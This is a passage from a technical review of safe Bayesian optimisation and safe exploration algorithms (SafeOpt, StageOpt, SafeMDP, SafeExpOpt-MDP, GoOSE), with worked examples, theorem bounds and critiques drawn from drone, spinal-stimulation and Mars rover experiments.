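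SafeOpt was also tested on two sets of recorded data. One contained ratings of 1,682 films by 943 users, and a film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below the average of all ratings. For a user who liked *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt's first four suggestions all scored above the threshold, while the fourth suggestion of an algorithm without a safety rule fell below it. Across all users, SafeOpt made unsafe suggestions "only very rarely".

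The other data set covered 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, using 126 electrode configurations. The function f was the electrical activity of the leg muscles. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable set, while the algorithm without a safety rule soon crossed the threshold. But muscle activity is a poor measure of safety. Sui and colleagues wanted a threshold partly because bad configurations are often painful, yet a configuration that caused a strong contraction and a lot of pain would have counted as safe.

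### Several safety functions, and a crash

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapted SafeOpt to small four-rotor aircraft. This version used β = 2 and certified settings from their confidence intervals alone, without a Lipschitz constant. It still had the weakness of using a single function for both performance and safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues then gave each safety requirement its own function in SafeOpt-MC (for "multiple constraints").

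In SafeOpt-MC, a new setting x′ is safe if, for every safety function g_i, some setting x in the safe set satisfies ℓ_i(x) − L d(x, x′) ≥ h_i. A different x can be used for each function. For example, a reading at 2.0 mA may show that x′ is comfortable, while a reading on another electrode may show that x′ causes no unwanted contraction. Each trial yields a reading of every function. Berkenkamp and colleagues treat the functions as one function of two inputs, the setting and the function's index. This let them extend the SafeOpt proof to several functions, and it also lets the model represent correlations, such as discomfort and contraction rising together.

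They tuned two controller parameters on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 while cameras tracked its position. They fixed the settings of the Gaussian process beforehand, because re-estimating them from data that the algorithm has selected can produce confidence intervals that do not contain the true function. In the first experiment the drone had to move one metre sideways, and the only safety requirement was that it not perform significantly worse than with the initial controller. The performance score penalised tilting, rotation and strong control inputs as well as distance from the target. After 30 flights the algorithm had found a fast, smooth controller without trying an unsafe one.

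The second experiment used a different controller and scored it only on how closely the drone kept to its target position. With safety still defined by performance alone, the algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive controllers, which changed position quickly but amplified measurement noise. The drone crashed, and Berkenkamp and colleagues stopped the run. They then added a second safety function, which kept the drone's rotation rate below 0.5 radians per second. This limit was tight, since the manoeuvre is hard to fly at less than 0.4 radians per second. The algorithm now stopped expanding its search in time to avoid a crash, and improved performance by increasing the damping instead.

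In the run that ended in a crash, the algorithm worked as designed and met the requirement it was given, but that requirement was the wrong one. Guarantees of this kind cover only harms that someone has written down as a safety function. This limitation matters more for patients than for drones because a patient can come to harm in more ways.

In a third experiment, the drone flew a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second and stayed within limits on rotation and tracking error. Berkenkamp and colleagues then added flying speed to the model as a context and raised it in steps, each time to the highest speed at which the model already identified a safe controller. They reached 1.8 metres per second, where the best controller was gentler than at low speed. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) lists later uses of SafeOpt and its variants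 on rotational drives, a pendulum and legged robots.

The assumption that the environment does not change suits a drone well, because the drone can return to its starting position after each flight and repeat the task. But Berkenkamp and colleagues mention that every experiment causes some wear, which they leave out of their model.

### Why the choice of units matters

SafeOpt-MC uses SafeOpt's selection rule and tries the setting with the widest interval for any function, whether performance or safety. The rule compares widths in different units, so its choice can depend on the units used. Suppose a patient rates comfort from 0 to 10 and a sensor measures grip in newtons. Setting A lies at the edge of the safe region, with comfort between 4 and 8 and grip between 50 and 55 newtons. Setting B lies well inside it, with comfort between 7.5 and 8 and grip between 60 and 90 newtons. The widest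 interval at A is 5 and the widest at B is 30, so the algorithm tries B. If the sensor had reported the same forces in kilonewtons, the grip intervals would be 0.005 and 0.03 wide, and the algorithm would try A because its comfort interval is 4 wide.

Berkenkamp and colleagues knew of this problem and suggested rescaling the data, or dividing each width by the variation expected of that function. Rescaling works if someone can say beforehand how much grip and comfort vary across settings, but it doesn't help when benefit has no numerical scale. Patients often find it easier to say which of two stimulations worked better than to score each one, and an earlier algorithm for spinal stimulation had relied on such comparisons. *Correlational Dueling Bandits with Application to Clinical Treatment in Large Decision Spaces* (2017) reports that this algorithm did no worse than specialised physicians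 and that paraplegic patients could stand with their full weight under the stimulation it chose.

### StageOpt step by step

StageOpt (Sui et al., 2018) avoids comparing benefit with harm by dealing with them in successive stages. It allows T trials in total, with at most T_0 in the first stage.

1. Compute a confidence interval for each safety function at each setting, and intersect it with the previous interval.
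2. Update the safe set as SafeOpt-MC does, so that a setting must clear the threshold on every safety function.
3. Find the expanders, and try the one with the widest interval for any safety function.
4. Repeat until all these intervals are narrower than ε or the T_0 trials are used up.
5. Spend the remaining trials on benefit. At each one, try the safe setting with the highest value of μ_f(x) + β s_f(x), where μ_f is the predicted benefit and s_f its standard deviation.

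The last step uses GP-UCB, a standard method which favours settings that look good or are still uncertain. GP-UCB alone does not account for safety, but here it can choose only from the safe set. Any other optimisation method could replace it.

The two stages can use different kinds of measurement. In a clinic, the first could consist entirely of questions about comfort, which would take the patient less time and effort than a grip test. The second can use comparisons instead of scores. The probability that the patient prefers setting x to setting y then depends on the difference in their benefits, for example as 1/(1 + exp(f(y) − f(x))). With this formula, a setting that is better by one unit is preferred about 73 per cent of the time. Sui and colleagues compare each trial with the one just before it. The safety functions still need numerical readings, since a patient who prefers x to y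 may find both painful.

Separating the stages still leaves some comparisons between different units. Step 3 takes the widest interval over all safety functions, so it would compare a comfort score with a skin temperature, as comfort and grip were compared before. The single tolerance ε also applies to all safety functions.

Turchetta and colleagues objected in 2019 that SafeOpt and StageOpt waste trials by exploring the entire safe region even when the task doesn't require it. In their example, the best setting is already known to be safe, yet StageOpt runs its trials near the safety limit. For a patient, this would mean trials close to the pain threshold that may never lead to a better treatment.

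### What the two theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 concerns the first stage. It assumes that the RKHS norms of the safety functions are bounded by B, that their Lipschitz constants are known and that the seed is safe. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tried is safe, and the safe set covers the ε-reachable region after at most t* trials, where t* is the smallest number satisfying

t* / (β² γ) ≥ C (|R| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / log(1 + 1/σ²).

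Here |R| is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect measurements, β is the interval multiplier at trial t*, and γ is the most information that t* trials could yield about the safety functions.

The theorem guarantees safety from the first trial, but full coverage takes far longer. With a noise level of σ = 0.05, 300 reachable settings and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 40,000, so even if β²γ were only 1, the theorem would guarantee full coverage only after about 40,000 trials. In practice the algorithm needs far fewer, because each reading also gives information about many neighbouring settings, which the proof hardly uses. The bound shows that exploration ends, but it doesn't help in planning a course of treatment.

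The coverage half also has a gap when there is more than one safety function. Sui and colleagues define an expander as a setting that could by itself certify a new setting on every safety function, but step 2 lets different neighbours certify it on different functions. Suppose a new setting lies at distance 1 from both A and B, with L = 1 and thresholds of 0. Comfort is 1.2 at A and 0.5 at B, and a second safety score is 0.5 at A and 1.2 at B. Accurate readings would certify the new setting, using A for comfort and B for the second score. But suppose the intervals have narrowed only to 0.8–1.6 for the higher values and 0.1–0.9 for the lower ones. Neither A nor B could then certify the new setting alone, so neither counts as an expander, and the first stage can end before the lower end of 0.8 rises to the required 1.0. SafeOpt-MC avoids this by counting a setting as an expander if it could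 help with any one safety function. The gap affects how much of the safe region StageOpt finds, but not the safety guarantee.

Theorem 2 covers the second stage. After enough trials, with probability at least 1 − δ, StageOpt has found a setting whose benefit is within ζ of the best in the region that the first stage certified. The proof bounds the average shortfall over Y trials by

(4√2 / √Y) · (B√γ + σ√(2γ(γ + 1 + log(1/δ)))).

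Once this average is at most ζ, at least one trial must have been that good. Identifying which one takes further judgement because each reading is noisy.

Both theorems rely on the bound B, a requirement that *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) sets out to remove.

### Tests on random functions

Sui and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of 25 by 25 settings with either one or three safety functions. They drew all functions at random from Gaussian processes, with the safety functions varying a tenth as much as the benefit. The safety threshold lay half a standard deviation above the mean, a level that a normally distributed quantity exceeds about 31 per cent of the time. About 31 per cent of the grid would therefore be safe with one safety function, but only about 3 per cent, or some 18 of the 625 settings, would be safe on all three if the functions were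 independent.

Each case used 30 combinations of functions, each started from 10 random safe seeds, for a total of 300 runs of 100 trials per algorithm. StageOpt's first stage ended when the safe region had not grown for 10 trials, or after 80 trials at the latest. StageOpt expanded the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached high-benefit settings sooner. The advantage was not large in every case, and the two performed about equally with one safety function and numerical feedback.

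A third method, constrained expected improvement, guarantees safety only for each trial separately. To match an allowed failure probability of 0.1 over the whole run, Sui and colleagues had to limit the probability to 0.001 per trial. Under that limit, the method explored too cautiously to find the best setting.

These tests favour StageOpt in one respect, because SafeOpt's choices depend mostly on uncertainty about the benefit when the benefit varies ten times as much as the safety functions. Rescaling, as Berkenkamp and colleagues had proposed, would reduce this disadvantage, but Sui and colleagues do not mention using it. The tests also draw the functions from the model's own distribution, so the model's assumptions are correct, which no one can be sure of with a patient.

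### The spinal cord trial

The clinical experiment involved one tetraplegic patient, who attempted gripping tasks in 564 trials over ten weeks. The stimulator had 32 electrode channels. StageOpt chose only the pattern of active electrodes, using comparisons to judge benefit. Frequency and amplitude were chosen by an exhaustive search over a narrow range.

Sui and colleagues report that StageOpt tried no unsafe patterns in 564 trials. If the trials were independent and equally risky, this result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.5 per cent per trial. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one person and depends on what the safety functions measured.

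The physicians were confident that the algorithm had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. They were relying on clinical judgement, since the bound in Theorem 1 is of no use for that number of trials. After about 400 trials, a smoothed curve of the patient's benefit rose above the benefit from the physicians' best choice, and Sui and colleagues concluded that StageOpt's treatments outperformed those of experienced physicians.

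That conclusion depends on the patient having stayed the same. If the trials were evenly spread, number 400 fell in the eighth week, after seven weeks of stimulation and practice. A rising curve could mean that the algorithm was finding better patterns, that the patient was recovering, or both. Suppose that the physicians' pattern gives a grip of 10 units in the first week and that recovery adds 0.5 units a week to every pattern. In the eighth week the algorithm's pattern gives 13. That is 3 units above the fixed line at 10, but the physicians' pattern would by then give 13.5. Separating the two effects would require testing both patterns again in the same session, late in the study and in random order. Sui and colleagues report no such test.

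This problem has less effect on the comparisons that guided the algorithm. Two trials a few minutes apart take place at almost the same stage of recovery, so slow improvement largely cancels out when their results are compared. StageOpt may well have ranked the patterns correctly even if the comparison with the physicians is biased.

Safety differs because the comfort readings are absolute. StageOpt intersects its intervals, so a lower end can rise but never fall, and a pattern certified in week two is still certified in week ten. If the patient regains sensation and the pattern begins to hurt, the algorithm cannot withdraw it. Berkenkamp and colleagues' practical version uses only the latest interval, so it can drop a setting, but it still averages old and new readings as though they measured the same quantity, and it never drops a setting from the seed.

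Sui and colleagues list the static assumption first among their topics for future work. On multi-criteria safe reinforcement learning, they cite Moldovan and Abbeel's return policies, Turchetta and colleagues' 2016 extension of SafeOpt to MDPs, and the 2018 algorithm by Wachi and colleagues, which also collects reward along the way.

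## 2016: Exploring step by step with a guaranteed way back

SafeOpt can try any setting it has certified as safe, whatever it tried before, but an agent in an MDP has to travel between states. A rover, for example, cannot take a reading beyond a ridge without driving there. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that certifying a state is therefore useful only if the agent can reach it and leave again without passing through an unsafe one. Turchetta and colleagues built this restriction into SafeOpt in 2016. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, learns an unknown safety function g while moving from state to state. It is given a deterministic transition model, so action a in state s always leads to the same next state, f(s, a). The aim is to find out how far the agent can safely go, not to collect reward.

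### Three conditions on a new state

Let S be the set of states that the agent already accepts as safe. A new state s may join S if it meets three conditions:

- It is certified: some state s′ in S satisfies g(s′) − ε − L d(s, s′) ≥ h. This is SafeOpt's rule, with ε again standing for the precision of the measurements.
- It is reachable: one action leads from some state in S to s.
- It is returnable: some sequence of actions leads from s back to S, and every state along the way is certified.

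To find the returnable states, one starts with S and adds every certified state from which a single action leads into S. One then adds every certified state from which a single action leads into this larger set, and repeats until nothing changes. In a finite MDP this takes at most as many rounds as there are states. If C is the set of certified states, Turchetta and colleagues write the result as R̄^ret(C, S). The states that meet all three conditions are then

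R_ε(S) = C ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret(C, S),

where R^reach(S) contains S and everything one action away from it. Each use of R_ε can make further states certifiable and reachable. Starting from the seed S_0 and applying it until the set stops growing gives R̄_ε(S_0), the most that any algorithm with precision ε can hope to classify as safe.

Only the first condition involves the unknown function. The other two depend on the map of possible moves, which the agent already has, so it can check them with ordinary graph search.

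A reviewer of the paper for the machine learning conference NIPS (2016) asked why the agent must be able to go back if every state it enters is safe. One reason is that a safe state may have no safe action, in which case the agent's next move does harm. But the condition also excludes some harmless states. If a one-way move led to a safe state where the agent could stay forever, nothing bad would happen there, but the agent could never explore the rest of the map. The return condition is therefore stricter than safety alone requires, and the extra strictness makes full exploration possible.

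### SafeMDP line by line

The algorithm cannot use g itself, so it replaces g(s′) − ε in the first condition with the lower end of a confidence interval. Each round goes as follows.

1. Update the confidence intervals for g, with ends ℓ(s) and u(s), as SafeOpt does. For states in the seed, the first interval runs from h upwards.
2. Form the certified set: every s for which some s′ in the old safe set satisfies ℓ(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h.
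3. Form the new safe set: the certified states that are reachable from the old safe set in one step and returnable to it.
4. Find the expanders: the states s in the new safe set for which u(s) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h for some uncertified s′.
5. Choose the expander with the widest interval as the next target.
6. Travel to it along the shortest path through certified states, using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes.
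7. Measure g there and update the Gaussian process.
8. Stop if there are no expanders, or if the widest interval among them is at most ε.

Steps 3 and 6 are the additions to SafeOpt. The candidate maximisers have gone, since there is nothing to maximise.

Step 5 ignores distance. The two most uncertain expanders may lie at opposite ends of the map, and another question from the NIPS review was whether the robot might oscillate between them. Turchetta and colleagues accept that the rule can lead to long paths between measurements, because its purpose is to learn as much as possible from each one. That trade-off is reasonable for a rover if driving takes little time and energy, but it would be a poor one in a clinic, where every move between states is a treatment session.

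So far safety has depended only on where the agent is, but it can also depend on what the agent does there. A patient may tolerate 4 mA after a gradual rise but find a sudden jump from 1 to 4 mA painful. Turchetta and colleagues handle this by changing the map, not the algorithm. For each action a in state s, they insert an extra state s_a. Taking the action moves the agent from s to s_a, where its only possible move is to f(s, a). The safety function's value at s_a then describes the jump, and SafeMDP certifies or rejects s_a like any other state. With four actions per state, the new map has up to five times as many states.

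### Five states in a line

The states are numbered 1 to 5, with a distance of 1 between neighbours, L = 1 and h = 0. The agent can move both ways between 1 and 2 and between 2 and 3. It can also move from 3 to 4, but the only move from 4 leads to 5. The seed is state 1, where the lower end of the interval is 2.0.

In the first round, state 2 passes the threshold test with 2.0 − 1 = 1.0, and state 3 just passes with 2.0 − 2 = 0. But state 3 is two moves away, so it is not added yet, and the safe set becomes {1, 2}. Suppose the interval at state 2 is still wide enough for a high reading to certify state 4, which makes state 2 an expander. The agent goes there, takes a reading, and obtains an interval from 1.2 to 1.8, which certifies nothing new.

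In the second round, state 3 is one move from the safe set and joins it. The agent goes there and obtains an interval from 1.5 to 1.9. The third round then looks like this:

| State | Threshold test | Reachable in one step | Way back | Safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes | In |
| 2 | 1.2 | Yes | Yes | In |
| 3 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes | In |
| 4 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | Yes | No | Out |
| 5 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 | No | No | Out |

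If the intervals are correct, state 4 is itself safe, so SafeOpt could try it. SafeMDP leaves it out because the only move from there leads to state 5, which may be harmful. State 5 could pass the test only if the lower end of the interval at state 3 rose to 2.0, which cannot happen because the upper end is already down to 1.9. No expanders remain, so the run ends with {1, 2, 3}.

Suppose instead that an action led from state 5 straight back to state 1, and that the readings at state 3 had given a lower end of 2.0. State 5 would then pass the test with a value of exactly 0, and the route 4–5–1 would be a certified way back. State 4 would join the safe set, and state 5 would follow a round later. Until then, the agent's way back from state 4 would pass through state 5, which would be certified but not yet in the safe set. This is why the path in step 6 runs through the certified set. In the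 paper's main text, the path runs through the smaller safe set, but the algorithm listing and the proof use the certified set.

The example also shows a small error in the stopping rule. If the interval at state 2 had already been 1.2 to 1.8 in the first round, and the upper end at state 1 had been below 3, there would have been no expanders. The algorithm as printed would then have stopped at {1, 2}, although state 3 was certified and one move away. Repeating steps 2 and 3 until the safe set stops growing, and only then testing whether to stop, fixes the error.

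### The theorem and the idea behind its proof

Turchetta and colleagues assume that g is Lipschitz continuous with known L, that its squared RKHS norm is at most B, and that the seed is safe and connected. They set the width of the intervals by

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the same information term as before, and the interval extends √β_t standard deviations to each side. Here δ is again a small probability of failure. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state on the agent's path satisfies g(s) ≥ h, and after at most t* readings the safe set contains all of R̄_ε(S_0) and nothing outside R̄_0(S_0), the set that perfect measurements would give. Turchetta and colleagues believed this to be the first proof of full exploration in an MDP under a safety constraint.

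Safety follows by induction. If the old safe set contains only safe states and the intervals are correct, then a newly certified s has a neighbour s′ with g(s) ≥ g(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ ℓ(s′) − L d(s, s′) ≥ h. The agent also needs a path between targets. From any state in the safe set, it can return to an earlier safe set, from there to a still earlier one, and so on back to the seed. Similarly, reachability gives a route from the seed to every state in the safe set. Since the seed is connected, the agent can travel between any two states in the safe set through certified states.

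The exploration half of the proof shows that the safe set keeps growing until it covers R̄_ε(S_0). Until then, at least one state outside the set must meet all three conditions for precision ε, because otherwise the set would already be complete. While the set is unchanged, the intervals at the expanders shrink to a width of at most ε, as in SafeOpt's proof. The algorithm then certifies the missing state and every state on its way back, so the set grows. It can grow only as many times as there are states to add, so the total number of readings is finite.

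Finite can still be very large. The condition on t* has almost the same form as StageOpt's:

t* / (β γ) ≥ C |R̄_0(S_0)| / ε², with the same C.

In the line of five states, three are safely reachable. With noise level σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 520, and β is above 8,000 even if γ is only 1. The theorem then guarantees full exploration of the three states only after more than four million readings. As with StageOpt, the bound is far too loose for planning.

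### The rover again

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on the Martian location that Moldovan and Abbeel had used, but with one-metre squares instead of 20-metre ones. The area measured 120 by 70 metres. The rover started on fairly flat ground. A hill too steep to climb was to one side, and below it was a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

The rover can climb at most 30 degrees, and attempting a steeper slope fails and may damage it. Safety depends on the move, so the experiment uses the extra states described above. The safety value of a move is the height of the square the rover leaves minus the height of the square it enters. The threshold is −tan(25°) metres, or about −0.47, which leaves a margin below the 30-degree limit. Driving down a one-metre drop has a value of +1 and is allowed, but driving back up has a value of −1 and is not, which is why some moves into the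 crater are one-way. The transition model treats Mars as flat, with every square reachable from its neighbours, so only the safety function is unknown.

The Gaussian process models heights, and therefore also safety, because the safety value of a move is the difference between two heights. The length scale, over which heights resemble each other, was 14.5 metres, and readings had a noise of 7.5 centimetres. Unlike the theorem, the experiment certified moves directly from the intervals, using L only to find expanders, and fixed β at 2, a choice aimed at safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

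Each method ran for 525 iterations or until its first unsafe action.

| Method | What it left out | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Nothing | Explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area and stayed out of the crater |
| Most uncertain safe move | Expanders | Stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area |
| No return condition | The way back | Soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target |
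| No safety threshold | The safety limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe action |
| Random moves | All three | Attempted an unsafe action after some exploration |

The method without a threshold failed even though it checked for a way back. On a flat map every move is reversible, so the check ruled nothing out. The method without a return condition took only safe steps, but the rover still got stuck. The first baseline progressed slowly because it measured whichever safe moves were most uncertain, including many that could not have shown any new ground to be safe. This supports the use of expanders.

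This is good evidence that each part of SafeMDP contributes, but the only competitors are a random walk and versions of SafeMDP with something removed. Two NIPS reviewers complained that the paper had no comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method, although it took its setting from them and claimed to need less computation. One reviewer also worried about Gaussian process settings that nobody knows in advance. Turchetta and colleagues say they had to tune these settings to get both safety and satisfactory exploration, and they attribute this need to the grid's limited resolution. A rover on unfamiliar ground would need the right settings before its first move.

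The claim about computation is plausible, since a shortest-path search takes much less computation than a large linear program. But the time needed for the Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of readings, so twice as many readings take about eight times as long. Murali and colleagues keep the reachability and returnability conditions but replace the Gaussian process with a local average, which estimates each state from a weighted mean of all readings within a distance λ. The algorithm stores running sums for every state, so a new reading changes only the sums nearby and takes the same time to process however many came before. On a 40 by 40 grid of Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds, against 10.73 for a method descended from SafeMDP that uses Gaussian processes. However, the local average needs more readings, and its error bound never falls below Lλ. In the line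 of five states, averaging over a distance of 1 would leave a possible error of 1 at every state. With the L = 0.08 that Murali and colleagues used in their experiments, the same distance would leave a possible error of only 0.08.

### How the guarantee compares with δ-safety

SafeMDP requires every state on the way out and back to satisfy the safety threshold, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 definition requires only that the agent can return to its starting state. SafeMDP's guarantee also covers the entire run with a single probability, while the risk allowed under the 2012 definition can accumulate as the agent replans.

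The two probabilities also mean different things. Moldovan and Abbeel average over a belief about possible worlds, so a policy that always strands the agent in one in ten of those worlds, and never in the others, is safe at level 0.9. An agent in one of the bad worlds gets no protection. SafeMDP's probability of 1 − δ holds in every world whose safety function satisfies the assumptions, and the only randomness it covers is the noise in the readings. SafeMDP therefore gives the stronger guarantee for a single patient or machine, provided that L and B are right.

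δ-safety is stronger in its reach. It applies when the effects of actions are random or unknown, and it lets the user accept a small risk of not returning in exchange for better exploration. SafeMDP has no such option, because a move without a certified way back is forbidden however valuable it might be.

SafeMDP uses a list of safe states. Moldovan and Abbeel showed with a counter-example that such a list cannot define safety in general, because the danger of an action may depend on how often the agent repeats it. The list works for SafeMDP because its moves are deterministic, so a way back that exists on the first visit to a state still exists on the hundredth. Where repetition does matter, as with a motor that wears out after a certain number of uses, the state would have to include the count, and the map would grow accordingly.

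### What SafeMDP assumes

The method requires knowing in advance which state each action leads to. Turchetta and colleagues concede that transitions are not deterministic in general, but argue that in their framework the safety function captures the uncertainty about the environment. This assumption suits the rover, whose controls have predictable effects as long as the ground is not too steep. It is a poor fit for a patient because, if tolerance is part of the state, the clinician would have to know exactly how each session will change it, which is one of the things the clinician is trying to find out. Later methods handle unknown transitions.

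A smaller step is to allow random moves with known probabilities. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) take this step in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* because they regard the neglect of randomness as the main gap in SafeMDP and its successors. Suppose that in the line of five states, the move from 2 to 3 overshoots one time in ten and lands in 4. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome would approve the move and eventually lose the agent. Shinde and colleagues therefore require every possible outcome of an action to be certified and returnable. In the example, the agent would have to stay in {1, 2} unless it had a safer way to reach 3.

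Shinde and colleagues also change the return condition. A state meets it if the agent can get back with probability 1, even if this takes many attempts, without ever risking a step outside the certified states. A move that works half the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it was is good enough, since at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 0.999. The agent can rely on repeated attempts here because the probabilities are known and each attempt is independent, unlike in the 2012 example, where the passage was either open or blocked for good. But even a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into an uncertified state rules out an action. For continuous state spaces, Shinde and colleagues model movement noise as Gaussian, relax the return condition and give up the guarantee that the agent can finish its task.

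The NIPS reviewers criticized the Lipschitz constant most sharply. One doubted that the algorithm would be very useful in practice because L is rarely known, and pointed out that choosing the highest possible value makes exploration slow. Such a choice can even prevent exploration. With L = 2.5 in the line of five states, a lower end of 2.0 at state 1 does not certify any other state, so the agent never moves. The same reviewer noted that safety often changes abruptly, as when a robot arm hits an obstacle, and then no finite L is correct. In some cases a different safety function helps, such as the distance to the obstacle, which changes gradually.

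SafeMDP also assumes that g stays fixed and, like StageOpt, cannot withdraw a certificate. This is worse in an MDP than in the static problem, where an outdated certificate leads to bad trials at the setting it covers. In an MDP, the state that has become unsafe may lie on the only way back, so the agent could be stranded even if its present position is still safe.

Finally, SafeMDP does not pursue reward. It explores a safe region just as thoroughly whether or not the region offers any reward, and planning a useful policy is left as a separate step afterwards. One of the NIPS reviewers asked whether the agent could collect reward while exploring, instead of exploring first.

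## 2018–2020: Collecting reward while learning what is safe

Wachi and colleagues describe how NASA's operators study a rover's panorama images at the end of each Martian day, pick out hazards and scientific targets, and plan a drive, usually of less than 100 metres. A rover that planned for itself would have to divide its time between learning where it can drive, finding scientifically interesting ground, and studying the interesting ground it has already found.

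Three algorithms from these years differ in how they balance learning what is safe against collecting reward. SafeExpOpt-MDP, by Wachi and colleagues, weighs exploration against reward at every step. GoOSE, which Turchetta and colleagues published in 2019, explores only when a separate learning algorithm proposes a decision not yet certified as safe. SNO-MDP, from Wachi and Sui's *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), explores first and collects reward afterwards, with a test for stopping the exploration early. Like SafeMDP, all three assume that the agent knows where each action leads.

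### Planning on two maps

SafeExpOpt-MDP uses SafeMDP's safe set and sorts the remaining states into unsafe and uncertain ones. A state s is unsafe if some state s′ satisfies u(s′) + L d(s, s′) ≤ h, because s is then at or below the threshold even under the most favourable values consistent with the readings. A state is also unsafe if the agent has certified it but has no certified way back from it. All other states outside the safe set are uncertain.

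The agent then plans twice. The optimistic MDP treats uncertain states as safe, and the pessimistic MDP treats them as unsafe. Planning in each gives the discounted reward that the agent could collect from any state onwards, written Ĵ for the optimistic MDP and J̄ for the pessimistic one. Both figures include a bonus for places whose reward the agent hardly knows, so the same calculation covers the search for reward. The agent moves to the safe state with the highest

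ηĴ + (1 − η)J̄ = J̄ + η(Ĵ − J̄),

where η is a weight between 0 and 1. However optimistic the plan, the next move always goes to a certified state.

The gap Ĵ − J̄ is an upper limit on what learning about safety could add to the reward. Suppose the agent can move to three safe squares, all bordering equally uncertain ground:

| Square | J̄ | Ĵ | Gap | Score with η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
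| B | 8 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 8 | 9 | 1 | 8.5 |

A method based only on uncertainty would not prefer one square to another. SafeExpOpt-MDP goes to B because the ground beyond B could hold a lot of reward if it is safe. Nothing beyond A could improve on what the agent can already collect, so the gap there is zero. If η were below one sixth, the agent would go to A and take the certain reward of 10. The weight η therefore acts like a guess at the probability that all the uncertain states are safe.

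This guess is the same everywhere, which is a weakness. A state that is almost certainly dangerous, but not yet proved so, contributes as much to Ĵ as one that is almost certainly safe. The gap also does not account for how many readings it would take to determine whether a state is safe, or whether readings could determine this at all.

The treatment of states without a way back can cause the opposite error, making Ĵ too low. In the line of five states from the last section, suppose that state 5 leads back to state 1 but is still uncertain. State 4 is certified, but its only move leads to state 5, so it is unsafe by definition and the optimistic MDP leaves it out. State 4 becomes safe once the agent certifies state 5. Until then, the optimistic plan omits a route that may well turn out to be safe.

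### What the consistency theorem leaves open

Wachi and colleagues prove that their score settles down. Let V̂* and V̄* be the best achievable values in the optimistic and pessimistic MDPs. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all but the first m time steps,

0 ≤ [ηĴ + (1 − η)J̄] − [ηV̂* + (1 − η)V̄*] ≤ ε.

The exploration bonuses thus end up distorting the score by at most ε. But the theorem does not bound the reward the agent collects. V̂* may depend on states that are unsafe, in which case the agent pursues a reward it can never collect. The theorem also doesn't show that the gap between the two MDPs closes. In the slides for their 2020 paper, Wachi and Sui list the 2018 method as having "no guarantee" of optimality. The method's safety guarantee is unaffected, because it depends only on moving within the safe set.

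The number of exceptional steps, m, can also be very large. For the bonus method used in the experiments, Wachi and colleagues quote a figure that grows with |S||A|N⁶/ε², where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and N is the planning horizon. With 900 states, five actions and a ten-step horizon, |S||A|N⁶ alone is 4.5 billion. The runs on a grid of that size lasted 100 steps. Wachi and colleagues leave finite-time convergence rates and an extension to several different safety and reward functions for future work.

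### Grid worlds and two areas of Mars

The first experiment used 100 randomly generated grids of 30 by 30 squares, with η = 0.5. Wachi and colleagues gave every method the same bonus for exploring reward, even Moldovan and Abbeel's method, which had originally used R-MAX. They also ran two agents for comparison, one that knew the safety function in advance and one that knew both the safety and reward functions.

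The other two experiments used real Martian terrain, with a reward of 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest and 0 elsewhere. One area measured 40 by 30 metres. The other, divided into 25-metre squares, covered 1.75 by 1.75 kilometres around Holden Crater, a former candidate landing site for the Mars 2020 rover. Percentages in brackets show how much of the area each method explored.

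| Method | Random grids, normalised reward | Small Mars area, reward | Holden Crater, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.774 ± 0.183 (7.4%) | 36 (5.3%) | 67 (11.8%) |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 0.740 ± 0.213 (8.6%) | 29 (5.8%) | 45 (12.9%) |
| SafeMDP | 0.701 ± 0.248 (10.6%) | 5 (6.7%) | 0 (15.3%) |
| Safety known | 0.841 ± 0.089 | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known | 1.000 | 63 | 458 |

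SafeExpOpt-MDP collected the most reward of the three exploring methods in every test, and explored the least. On the grids, its lead is small compared with the spread. If the spreads are standard deviations over 100 independent runs, its lead of 0.034 over Moldovan and Abbeel's method is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be chance, while its lead of 0.073 over SafeMDP is about 2.4 standard errors and more convincing. In the Mars tests, its leads over Moldovan and Abbeel's method are larger, at 24 and 49 per cent, but each comes from a single area and has no reported spread.

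SafeMDP's poor results on Mars are expected, since it ignores reward and the reward there lies in one place. The bottom two rows show that at Holden Crater, knowing the safety function in advance would have raised the reward only from 67 to 78, while knowing the reward as well would have raised it to 458. The rover started on safe ground with no reward, and everything around it looked equally promising. Wachi and colleagues report that it moved at random until it found the region of interest. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing where the reward was, which a better rule for exploring safety cannot fix.

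### GoOSE: exploring on request

Turchetta and colleagues took a more modular approach. Good algorithms already exist for optimising an unknown function, or for choosing what to measure next, when every decision is safe. GoOSE ("goal-oriented safe exploration") wraps any such algorithm, which they call the oracle. The oracle proposes a decision without regard to safety, and GoOSE finds out whether it is safe.

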